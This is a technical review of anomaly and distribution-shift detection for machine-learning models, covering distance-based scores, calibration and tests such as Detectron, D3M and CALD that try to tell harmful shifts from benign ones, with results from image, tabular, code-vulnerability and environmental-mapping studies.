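Some detectors use their own scores to choose which examples to store, which creates a feedback loop. Balachandran models the chance that the next stored example is wrong as $a+b\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of wrong examples already stored. For $b<1$, that share settles at $a/(1-b)$. With $a=0.04$, it settles at 8% if $b=0.5$ and at 80% if $b=0.95$. The slope $b$ measured in the experiments was about 0.95. When anomalies were rare and came in bursts, detectors that stored inputs they judged anomalous filled their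 stores with normal inputs and lost 0.163 in AUROC. Detectors that stored inputs they judged normal, which is closer to refreshing a reference set, lost only 0.026.

Judging each candidate against a fixed, clean set breaks the loop, and it kept the share of wrong examples in the store of anomalies below 11.2%. But using the same check for a reference set would also reject normal data that have moved far from the old examples. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) instead keeps several normal patterns, switching them on and off over time so that recurring anomalies don't gradually come to be treated as normal.

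Balachandran also sets thresholds directly on the unlabelled stream. If a share $\pi$ of the stream is anomalous, flagging the top $\alpha(1-\pi)$ of all inputs keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, even if every flagged input is normal. The method uses a cautious upper estimate of $\pi$. Its false-alarm rate stayed within the 10% limit in all 1,695 tested cases with drift and averaged 4.2%. It found a median of 67% of the anomalies that a correctly calibrated threshold would have found.

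No method without labels can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the anomalies look exactly like the most extreme share $\alpha$ of normal inputs. That region then holds $\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)$ of the stream. Harmless drift could have produced the same stream, so a rule that respects the false-alarm limit under drift may flag only a share $\alpha$ of it. It therefore catches at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

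of the anomalies. With 5% anomalies, the limit is 69% at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 17% at a rate of 1%. A lasting fault and a new normal condition can be indistinguishable in this way, and somebody has to inspect the machine to tell them apart. A small check is already informative. If 20 randomly chosen recent inputs all prove normal, the operator can be 95% confident that faults make up less than 14% of them.

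### Testing an input after the detector has flagged it

If an operator tests a flagged input against a few trusted examples before acting on the alarm, an ordinary test would be misleading because the detector has already picked out extreme inputs. Suppose normal readings follow a standard normal distribution and the detector flags those above 1.645, the top 5%. A reading of 2.0 has an ordinary p-value of 0.023, which looks convincing, but 45% of flagged normal readings are at least that high. Selective inference uses the second figure, the probability of a reading at least this high given that the detector raised an alarm.

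*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (Cao, Dang and Vo, 2026) presents such a test for Deep SVDD, the distance-to-centre detector from the Kyoto traffic comparison. The test compares a flagged input with the mean of a few normal reference examples. On artificial data with five independent, normally distributed features, it wrongly confirmed about 5% of flagged normal inputs, as intended, whether it used 5, 10, 15 or 20 reference examples. The share of true anomalies it confirmed also hardly changed with the number of examples.

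A few reference examples are enough because the test treats the covariance as known and uses the examples only to estimate the mean. Going from 20 examples to 5 increases the standard deviation of the difference between an input and the reference mean by just 7%. Real applications need a separate set of normal data to estimate the covariance.

The guarantee is exact only if normal inputs share one mean and have Gaussian noise with that covariance, the reference examples are truly normal inputs, and the detector and its threshold stay fixed. The error rate stayed near 5% in simulations with three other noise distributions, but the proof doesn't cover those distributions or shift. If the five examples come from the old condition, normal inputs from the new one have a different mean, so the test tends to confirm false alarms. Five verified examples from the new condition would correct the mean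 but are too few to show whether the covariance has changed.

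## Whether distance predicts a model's errors on single inputs

An input's distance from the reference set doesn't reliably show whether the monitored model is wrong about it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Every label it could give was wrong, but the dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from pictures of the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. In the radar experiment of Rainey and colleagues, by contrast, the detectors flagged many clean images that the classifiers labelled correctly.

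An error-ranking AUROC measures how well distance predicts errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input the model gets wrong lies farther from the reference set than a randomly chosen input it gets right.

### When distance should track error

Suppose a model predicts a number $m(x)$ and the true value is $f(x)$. Let $x_1$ be the nearest training example, at distance $d$. If the prediction changes by at most $L_m$ per unit of distance and the true value by at most $L_f$, then

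$$|m(x)-f(x)|\;\le\;|m(x_1)-f(x_1)|+(L_m+L_f)\,d .$$

This is an upper limit, so it restricts errors close to the training data but still allows a model to extrapolate correctly far from it. The limit is useful only if the true value changes slowly with distance, which requires measuring distance in features that matter for the answer. The model must also fit its training examples well, because noisy data leave a large error even at distance zero. Finally, $f$ must be the same for source and target, because if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, errors rise without any increase in distance.

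### Area of applicability

Environmental scientists often train a model on field measurements from a few places and then use it to map a whole continent. They use distance to decide where they can trust the map. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define the area of applicability as the area where the model's cross-validation error holds on average. Cross-validation splits the training data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others.

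Their dissimilarity index is a nearest-neighbour distance. They scale each input variable to a standard deviation of 1 and multiply it by its importance in the model, $w_j$. With $\bar d$ for the average distance between training points, the index is

$$\text{DI}(x)=\frac{1}{\bar d}\,\min_i\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j-x_{ij})^2}.$$

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the index across the training points, with each point's index computed using only points outside its own fold. The cross-validation error comes from predictions made at these distances, so it should apply to new places that are no farther from the training data.

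Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated prediction tasks across Europe. With the 95th percentile as the threshold, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. In one simulation they examined in detail, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside, compared with a cross-validation error of 0.08. The correlation between the index and the size of the error was 0.71, and it fell to 0.62 without the importance weights.

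The choice of cross-validation folds determines both the error estimate and the area where it applies. In another simulation, the training points formed 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave an error estimate of 0.021, which applied only in a small area close to the clusters. Leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039, which applied over a much larger area. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) therefore recommends choosing folds whose distances to the remaining training data match the distances between prediction points on the map and the training data.

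These simulations suit the method because the mapped value was a clear function of the climate variables, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error where the inputs predict the outcome poorly. The distance to the nearest training point also doesn't show whether one training point or hundreds lie nearby, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the threshold. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) changes the threshold to the third quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

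Results with learned embeddings are less consistent. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) predicted canopy height and elevation from each of two satellite embeddings, holding out 88 regions or climates for each variable. They compared distances in the original embeddings with distances in a sparse code, which describes each pixel by a few active features out of about a thousand. For canopy height, distance in the sparse code ranked errors better in 77 of the 88 cases with one embedding and 75 with the other. For elevation, it ranked them no better in 47 and 39 of the 88 cases, respectively. They conclude that users should check the distance against held-out errors for each new prediction task. They also warn that cropland can lie close to forest training pixels in an embedding, so a forest model may fail on cropland even when the distance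 is small.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Software security is a hard case for distance because a patch can change the correct label by editing a few characters. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) tests distance on 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair contains a function with a memory or resource-safety flaw and the same function after the fix. The classifier labels each function as vulnerable or patched, so random guessing is right half the time.

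The researchers kept 845 pairs for testing. Some resembled the training data, while others came from three kinds of shift. For the pattern shift, they grouped fixes by their changed lines and withheld whole groups from training. For the project shift, they withheld entire projects, such as the database PostgreSQL, and for the time shift, vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024.

| Test code | Share of pairs | Mean distance | Both functions labelled correctly |
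|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 47.1% | about 0.49 | 39.5% |
| New fix patterns | 21.1% | about 0.65 | 22.5% |
| Unseen projects | 17.5% | about 0.65 | 18.9% |
| Later vulnerabilities | 14.3% | 0.705 | 19.8% |

The main classifier was a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT, a network pretrained on code, and it labelled 61.4% of the test functions correctly. The distance score was one minus the cosine similarity to the nearest training function, measured in an early layer of the network. The researchers sorted the test functions by this distance and divided them into ten groups of 169.

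The classifier's accuracy was 0.834 on the tenth of inputs nearest the reference data and 0.479 on the farthest tenth. The share of patched functions it labeled vulnerable rose from 16.7% in the nearest tenth to 63.1% in the farthest. However, using distance to rank single inputs by how likely the classifier was to get them wrong gave an AUROC of only 0.593.

The researchers also used CodeBERT distances to predict the errors of a larger language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Its accuracy fell from 0.680 on the nearest tenth of inputs to 0.539 on the farthest tenth, and the AUROC for ranking its errors by distance was 0.556.

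### Why a steep fall in accuracy gives a weak ranking

The 35-point drop compares only the nearest and farthest tenths of the test set, which contain about 28 and 88 of its roughly 650 errors. More than 80% of the errors are therefore in the eight groups between, where accuracy changes more slowly. Half of the drop occurs just after the nearest tenth. Based on the averages that Ievtushenko and colleagues report, accuracy was about 66% in the second and third groups, 62% in the next three and 55% in the three after that.

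Guessing also limits how well a score can rank errors. Even in the farthest tenth, the classifier labeled 81 of 169 functions correctly. Suppose a classifier always labels some functions correctly and flips a coin for the rest. With an accuracy of 61.4%, it would be guessing on 77% of the functions. A score that perfectly separated these from the other 23% would have an error-ranking AUROC of only 0.69, because half of the guesses would be correct.

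The paired design also makes errors harder to predict from distance. The two functions in a pair have opposite labels but share most of their text, so they usually lie at similar distances from the training data. If the classifier gives both the same label, exactly one prediction is wrong, and distance can hardly show which. The reported accuracies imply that the classifier did this in about 64% of the test pairs, which produced roughly five out of six errors. Distance might predict errors better in ordinary code, where most functions have no near-identical partner with the opposite label.

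Even a weak ranking can be useful for selective prediction, in which a tool answers only when its prediction seems reliable and sends the other inputs to a person. If the tool skipped the farthest 40% of functions, where accuracy was 53.4%, its accuracy on the rest would be about 67%. Answering only for the nearest 30% would raise this to 71.6%, but people would have to check the other 70% of functions, and more than a quarter of the tool's answers would still be wrong.

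### The farthest code was not the hardest

Code with later vulnerabilities lay farthest from the training data, but the classifier labelled 57.4% of it correctly, compared with 51.7% for code from unseen projects. Ievtushenko and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the shift. They argue that vulnerable and patched functions move away from the training data in much the same way over time, so the difference between them is partly preserved. An unseen project has its own macros and programming conventions, which can move patched functions toward vulnerable training examples.

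Two findings support this explanation. First, unseen projects were the only group whose patched functions lay closer, on average, to the centre of the vulnerable training functions than to the centre of the patched ones. Second, the gap in accuracy comes from false alarms. The classifier called 50.7% of the patched functions from unseen projects vulnerable, while the figures for later code imply about 40%. It missed about 46% of the vulnerable functions in both groups.

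The two groups contain only about 300 and 240 functions, so the 5.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the greater distance of later code did not lead to more errors.

Accuracy also varied with the type of flaw. For use-after-free flaws, where a program uses memory it has already released, accuracy was 0.542 at a mean distance of 0.566. Null-pointer flaws had a higher mean distance, 0.659, but also higher accuracy, 0.600. A use-after-free flaw can depend on events far apart in a program, which a short excerpt may not show.

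The neighbours' labels provide information that a plain distance ignores. For each patched function, the researchers compared its distances to nearby vulnerable and nearby patched training functions. This comparison predicted false alarms on patched code with an AUROC of 0.636. The false-alarm rate rose from 9.4% in the tenth of functions with the lowest predicted risk to 58.8% in the tenth with the highest.

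### The effect of layer, whitening and k

Ievtushenko and colleagues chose the distance settings that best separated the three shifted groups from familiar code. These settings reached a mean AUROC of 0.739, which measures how well distance detects unfamiliar code, not how well it predicts errors.

- *Layer.* The AUROC was 0.500 before the first layer, where the vector used as the embedding is still the same for every function. It rose to 0.711 after one layer, peaked at 0.739 in the third and was 0.708 in the last. The researchers suggest that later layers discard differences between programs that don't help with classification.
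- *Whitening.* This transformation gives the embeddings the same spread in every direction and removes correlations between directions, so that a few dominant directions don't control the distance. It raised the best AUROC from 0.710 to 0.739. A simplified Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.547, probably because code forms many small clusters that a few means describe poorly.
- *Neighbours.* The AUROC fell from 0.739 at k = 1 to 0.676 at k = 10 and 0.598 at k = 100. A function can be familiar because it closely matches one training example, even if the next 99 are quite different. Unseen projects were an exception, with their best result (0.776) at k = 3.

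The settings that detect shift best may not rank errors best, so different settings might raise the error-ranking AUROC above 0.593. Other choices the researchers made may make the results better than they would be in practice. For example, they shortened long functions to the lines around the known fix, which a real scanner couldn't do.

### Using anomaly scores to adjust confidence

A distance score that can't identify individual errors may still improve a model's stated confidence, because calibration depends on average accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In the code study, Qwen's average confidence fell only from about 0.81 in the nearest tenth of inputs to 0.78 in the farthest, so its overconfidence grew from about 13 percentage points to 24. Lowering confidence as distance grows could correct this.

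Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tried this approach on a small self-driving car. A network looks at the camera image and predicts the probability $p$ that the car will still be safely on the track a given number of time steps later. The researchers compute two anomaly scores between 0 and 1. The visual score $\rho$ measures how poorly an autoencoder reconstructs recent images. The dynamics score $\delta$ is a Mahalanobis distance based on steering patterns and the uncertainty of a model that predicts the car's motion. The adjusted probability is

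$$\tilde p=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right),\qquad T=T_0\,e^{\,w_\rho\rho+w_\delta\delta}.$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the sigmoid function is its inverse. A larger temperature $T$ moves the probability toward 0.5. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 changes 0.95 to 0.81. The adjustment never moves a prediction across 0.5, so it lowers the confidence of a wrong answer but doesn't correct it.

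The researchers fitted the weights on artificial disturbances such as fog and pixelation. They then tested the car in darkness, with blurred images, with disturbed steering and throttle commands, and with processing delays. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency.

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.274 |
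| One fixed temperature | 0.218 |
| Temperature based on kNN density | 0.184 |
| Average over altered copies of the image | 0.162 |
| The same, with the dynamics score | 0.148 |
| The same, with the visual score | 0.116 |
| The same, with both scores | 0.116 |

The improvement from 0.162 to 0.116 comes almost entirely from the autoencoder. Adding the Mahalanobis score to the visual score made no significant difference. Mao and colleagues explain that a steering fault soon drives the car off course, which makes the camera images unusual too. The smaller improvement, from 0.218 to 0.184, is the evidence for distances between embeddings.

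The adjustment assumes that a given anomaly score means roughly the same reliability, whatever caused the score. If darkness and blur gave the same score but darkness caused twice as many errors, one formula couldn't calibrate both. The four tests support the assumption, but they come from one car on a 20-metre indoor track.

### Combining distance with confidence

Distance and confidence tend to fail on different inputs, as they did with in-context models. If a classifier knows cats and dogs, a fox may fall between the two classes, where confidence is low but the nearest training pictures are close. An input far from both classes may get high confidence, and there distance is more useful. In 2023, Park, Jung and Teoh, in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined the two by multiplication:

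$$S(x)=s(x)\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}s(x_i)\,\text{sim}(x_i,x).$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's confidence and $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between embeddings. The sum uses the $k$ reference examples with the largest products of confidence and similarity, so examples with low confidence count for less. A low $S$ marks an anomaly.

Park and colleagues tested the method under natural shift by taking the normal test images from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes as ImageNet. With a RegNet classifier, the combined score missed 22.0% of images from unknown classes, compared with 32.9% for confidence alone and 33.7% for kNN. On the original ImageNet, the corresponding rates were 16.5%, 24.7% and 31.3%. The combined score kept its advantage under this fairly mild shift, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 82.8%. However, the test measured only detection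 of unknown classes and didn't count mistakes on known ones.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that accepts a prediction only if the classifier's confidence and a second score both pass their thresholds. An accepted prediction counts as an error if the label is wrong or the image belongs to an unknown class. The table shows the share of errors among accepted predictions, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Unknown classes are "near" if they resemble the known ones and "far" otherwise.

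| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| kNN | 0.221 | 0.347 | 0.261 | 0.103 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.340 | 0.465 | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| Confidence and kNN | 0.197 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.079 |
| Confidence and Mahalanobis | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |

Confidence alone beat both distances in every column except CIFAR-100 with far classes, where kNN did better. Adding kNN to confidence reduced errors by about a fifth on ImageNet with far classes, but by only 3% to 5% with near ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) similarly finds that scores based on the margin between classes work best for smaller shifts, while scores based on geometry work best for larger ones.

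The table favours the pairs because the researchers chose the best thresholds using the test data, so adding a second score could never make the result worse. In a stricter test, they set the thresholds on one collection of unknown images and applied them to another. Confidence paired with ReAct, a score that doesn't use distance, reached an F1 of 0.260, against 0.244 for confidence alone and 0.249 for ReAct alone.

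## Whether a distance alarm separates harmful from harmless shift

An operator monitoring a model usually wants to know whether its accuracy on recent inputs has dropped overall. Averaging distances over a batch makes even small shifts easy to detect. If distance scores are normally distributed and a shift raises them by 0.3 standard deviations on average, a shifted input scores higher than a source input only 58% of the time. But the mean over 128 inputs has a standard deviation about 11 times smaller than a single score's, so an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 96% of shifted batches. The alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the model may still be as accurate as before.

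Labels would show whether a shift is harmful, but operators often lack them when an alarm sounds. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) study a hospital model in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. The model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so the correct answer can take two weeks to arrive. In other tasks, an expert has to supply every label. Needless alarms interrupt service, and staff who receive too many may stop responding. Needless alarms can also harm the people a model would have served. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) warn in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that a hospital might give its patients worse care because an alarm kept it from using a model.

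### Fourteen shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* tests whether alarms correspond to losses of accuracy. The researchers monitored two in-context models, TabPFN and TabICL, on seven ordinary tables and seven datasets of image or text embeddings, which the models read as tables. For each dataset, they used 50 source batches to set a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, then scored 50 shifted batches. Each batch had 128 rows, and they ran the procedure ten times. They compared their own method, CALD, with 15 existing scores.

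A shift counts as harmful here if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 percentage points. This limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray by chance. With 1,280 test rows from each side of the shift, a drop larger than $\sqrt{\ln(20)/1280}=0.048$ has a probability of at most 5% if nothing has changed.

The table gives the share of shifted batches that each method flagged. The first seven shifts are benign, so low values are better there, and the last seven are harmful.

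| Shift | Accuracy change, points | kNN | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records, men to women) | +9.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Diabetes (emergency to planned admissions) | +2.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Amazon (reviews by new people) | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Credit (clients with more education) | −2.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
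| Folktables (another US state) | −3.1 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Bank (sales calls before and after the 2008 crash) | −4.4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CelebA (faces with a new mix of sex and hair colour) | −4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| CivilComments (comments that mention identity groups) | −7.4 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from another hospital) | −8.9 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
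| Waterbirds (birds on unusual backgrounds) | −11.6 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR (newly collected pictures of the same classes) | −12.4 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| UCI Heart (patients from another hospital) | −15.6 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| PACS (photographs to drawings and paintings) | −27.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covertype (forest at higher elevations) | −83.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

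The kNN score used the mean distance to the five nearest context rows in the model's embedding. It flagged at least 95% of batches for six of the seven harmful shifts, but only 10% for CIFAR, where accuracy fell by 12.4 points. It also flagged every batch for five of the seven benign shifts, including Adult, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Averaged over datasets, kNN flagged 86% of both harmful and benign batches, so its alarm did not distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones in this benchmark.

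Mahalanobis distance did worse, flagging 87% of benign batches and 64% of harmful ones. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all classes together, which removes much of the change that affects every class alike. It flagged 39% of benign batches, but only 40% to 67% of batches for five of the harmful shifts.

The benign labels need some caution because the 4.8-point limit depends on the number of test rows and doesn't measure the consequences of lost accuracy. CelebA counts as benign even though its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.8%, which nearly doubled the error rate. With ten times as many rows, the limit would be 1.5 points, and Credit, Folktables, Bank and CelebA would count as harmful if their accuracy drops stayed the same. Adult and Diabetes would still count as benign under a different limit because their accuracy rose, yet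 kNN flagged every batch from both.

### The region where the model errs

A lemma in *When to Trust a PFN* explains how distance and accuracy can come apart. Let $q$ and $p$ be the source and target densities, this time over inputs together with their correct labels, and let $w=p/q$. Let $\ell$ be 1 for examples the model gets wrong and 0 for those it gets right. The error rate is $\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]$ on the source and $\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_q[w\,\ell]$ on the target, so

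$$\text{drop in accuracy}=\mathbb{E}_q\big[(w-1)\,\ell\,\big].$$

Examples that the model gets right contribute nothing to this average. Accuracy therefore changes only if the shift makes the examples in the mistake region, where the model errs, more or less common overall. The same steps for a distance score $s$ give

$$\text{rise in average distance}=\mathbb{E}_q\big[(w-1)\,s\,\big].$$

Every example with a positive distance adds to the average distance, whether or not the model gets it right. The average distance and the error rate move together only if distances are larger where the model errs, and that link can be weak. In the study of vulnerable code, for example, distance separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of only 0.593.

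Suppose 80% of source inputs lie in a dense region, where the average distance is 1 and the model errs on 10% of inputs. The other 20% lie in a sparse region, where the average distance is 2. A shift then raises the sparse region's share to 60%, so the average distance rises from 1.2 to 1.6. The effect on accuracy depends on the error rate in the sparse region.

| Error rate in the sparse region | Overall error before | Overall error after | Accuracy |
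|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 22% | Falls by 8 points |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | Stays the same |
| 5% | 9% | 7% | Rises by 2 points |

A distance alarm would respond the same way in all three cases. The Adult dataset resembles the last case. Few women in the 1994 census had high incomes, so a prediction of "low income" was right more often for women than for men.

The lemma assumes that every kind of target example also occurs in the source. The model's mistakes on source data don't show how it will perform on kinds of examples that don't occur there.

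### Image benchmarks that accept altered pictures

Image researchers face a similar problem with single inputs. In a full-spectrum evaluation, altered pictures of known classes count as normal, so flagging one lowers a detector's score. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a blurry picture of a dog.

Severe image corruption makes new classes much harder to detect. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using five out-of-distribution datasets. The average AUROC of kNN fell from 0.885 on clean images to 0.649 under 15 kinds of corruption at their strongest level. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the share of out-of-distribution images that kNN missed rose from 46% to 84%. The classifier's confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.634 on the corrupted images, so the problem isn't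 specific to distances.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorted images by their degree of semantic and covariate shift and found that detectors did best when semantic shift was large and covariate shift was small. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), detectors tended to score corrupted pictures of known classes as more anomalous than clean pictures of new classes.

A full-spectrum evaluation doesn't measure harm, because it counts a blurry photo of a dog as normal even if the classifier calls it a cat. *ImageNet-OOD* therefore separates two goals. New-class detection accepts every altered picture of a known class, while failure detection accepts only those that the classifier labels correctly. Flagging the misclassified dog is a mistake in new-class detection but correct in failure detection, which is what an operator who worries about accuracy needs.

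### Tests based on disagreement

Another way to look for harm is to test how firmly the training data determine a model's predictions on new inputs. If a second classifier can agree with the model on the training data but disagree with it on the new batch, the training data give little support for the model's predictions there. Ginsberg and colleagues based their Detectron test on this idea.

1. Train a new classifier to label the training data correctly and to contradict the original model on the new batch. With $m$ inputs in the batch, each gets a weight of $1/(m+1)$, so contradicting all of them is worth less than getting one more training example right.
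2. Set aside the inputs on which the new classifier disagrees, and train another classifier to contradict the model on the rest. Use up to five classifiers.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed with the model.
4. Repeat this with 100 normal batches, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share exceeds the 95th percentile of theirs.

Detectron flagged 83% of batches of 50 pictures from CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected pictures in the table above. A version based on the entropy of the classifiers' predictions flagged 92%. Relative Mahalanobis distance flagged 4%, which is no better than chance at a 5% false-alarm rate. Detectron flagged 97% of batches of just ten tissue images from another hospital, and relative Mahalanobis distance flagged 16%. Accuracy fell substantially in all three shifts that Ginsberg and colleagues tested, so their results show that Detectron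 is sensitive but not whether it also flags harmless shift.

Detectron needs the training data and several rounds of training for each batch. Nguyen and colleagues avoid both with D3M, which gives the model a last layer that represents many plausible decision boundaries. D3M draws sets of predictions from these boundaries and finds the largest share of predictions in any set that differs from the model's usual answers. D3M raised few alarms on hospital records from 2018 onward, where the model's performance barely changed. It also detected a harmful shift from younger to older patients.

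D3M is less stable on small batches. With 20 heart patients, it detected the shift 25% of the time on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Its benchmark results are also hard to compare with Detectron's, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed 10% false alarms, while the Detectron figures they list match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at a 5% false alarm rate.

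Disagreement can also give an upper limit on a model's error. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) searches for a simple classifier that agrees with the model on the source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target data. If even the best such classifier rarely disagrees with the model on the target, the model's error there should be low. This assumes that the true labels don't follow a more complicated rule than the search can find, and no limit on error is possible without some assumption of this kind. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that some loss functions used in the search underestimate the possible disagreement, which can put the supposed upper limit below the true error.

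### How CALD works

Retraining an in-context model for every batch would be impractical, so CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) changes only the decoder, the last layers that turn an embedding into class probabilities. It also needs 128 anchors, which are labelled source rows that are not in the context.

1. Record the model's predicted class $\hat y$ for each row of the new batch.
2. Fine-tune the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchors' true labels while moving away from the recorded predictions on the batch.
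3. Record the loss on the anchors, then restore the original decoder.
4. Do the same with 50 source batches, and raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of theirs.

With $C$ classes, step 2 minimises the sum

$$L=L_{\text{anchor}}+\text{mean}_{x\in\text{batch}}\;\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\ne\hat y(x)}-\ln p(c\mid x).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the anchors. The second is small when the model spreads its probability over the classes it did not originally predict.

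A low anchor loss sets off the alarm because it suggests that the batch differs from the anchors. If the batch resembles the anchors, any change to the decoder that contradicts the batch also worsens the predictions for similar anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch lies elsewhere in the embedding, the decoder can contradict it with little effect on the anchors, so their loss falls.

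The gradients show the same thing. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the anchor term and the batch term, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. One step changes the anchor loss by about

$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_a\rVert^2+\langle g_a,g_b\rangle\right).$$

Suppose $\lVert g_a\rVert^2=1$. If the inner product is −0.8 for a source batch, the anchor loss falls by $0.2\,\eta$. If it is 0 for a shifted batch, the loss falls by $\eta$, five times as much. Removing the batch term gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for telling shifted batches from source batches, as expected, because the batch no longer influenced the decoder.

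The false-alarm guarantee uses the same ranking argument as conformal p-values, but ranks whole batches instead of single examples. With 50 calibration batches and a 5% threshold, the paper's limit on the false-alarm rate is 7%. CALD is slower than a distance score, taking 8.4 seconds per batch with TabPFN and 2.8 seconds with TabICL on a fast graphics processor. The 15 other scores each take less than 0.7 seconds.

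### What it achieves and where it fails

With TabICL, CALD flagged 95% of harmful batches and 43% of benign ones, averaged over datasets. With TabPFN, it flagged 77% and 53%. Both separated the two kinds of shift better than kNN. However, in their summary, the researchers often report only the result from whichever model did better on each dataset, a choice an operator couldn't make without labels. The model's average confidence, a much simpler score, came close, flagging 95% of harmful batches and 55% of benign ones.

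CALD failed on Bank and Diabetes, flagging at least 92% of their batches with either model. With TabPFN, the gap in anchor loss between source and shifted batches was larger on Diabetes, where accuracy rose, than on Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points. The lemma explains why this can happen, since the anchor loss responds to differences in the embedding whether or not the model errs there. In Diabetes, planned and emergency admissions differ in nearly every column.

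Even on Adult, where CALD correctly raised no alarm, the result is not clear evidence that it can identify benign shift. The anchor loss separated men's records from women's perfectly, but CALD raises an alarm only when the loss is low, and the women's batches had higher losses.

The paper's main theorem offers little support for these results. It proves that a shifted batch gives a lower expected anchor loss if its embeddings are nearly perpendicular to those of the anchors. The researchers estimated this condition on ten datasets, and it failed on all ten. The cosine between the two sets of embeddings had to be below 0.0083 even on the most favourable dataset, but the smallest estimate was 0.50. They also measured the gradients directly and found less conflict under shift on nine of the ten datasets, so the proposed mechanism may well be right even though the theorem doesn't apply.

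The benchmark results also benefit from tuning on known shifted data. For each dataset and model, the researchers tried three learning rates and chose the largest one at which the order of the source and shifted anchor losses stabilized. An operator can't do this before a shift occurs, and the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover this selection step. A fixed rate of 0.001 lowered the average AUROC by only 0.005, and measured false-alarm rates averaged between 6.4% and 6.8%. But some individual results changed much more, such as CIFAR with TabICL, where the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.769. In a separate test with TabPFN and the fixed rate, CALD flagged 37% of PACS batches and 29% of UCI Heart batches, compared with 100% and 71% in the main benchmark.

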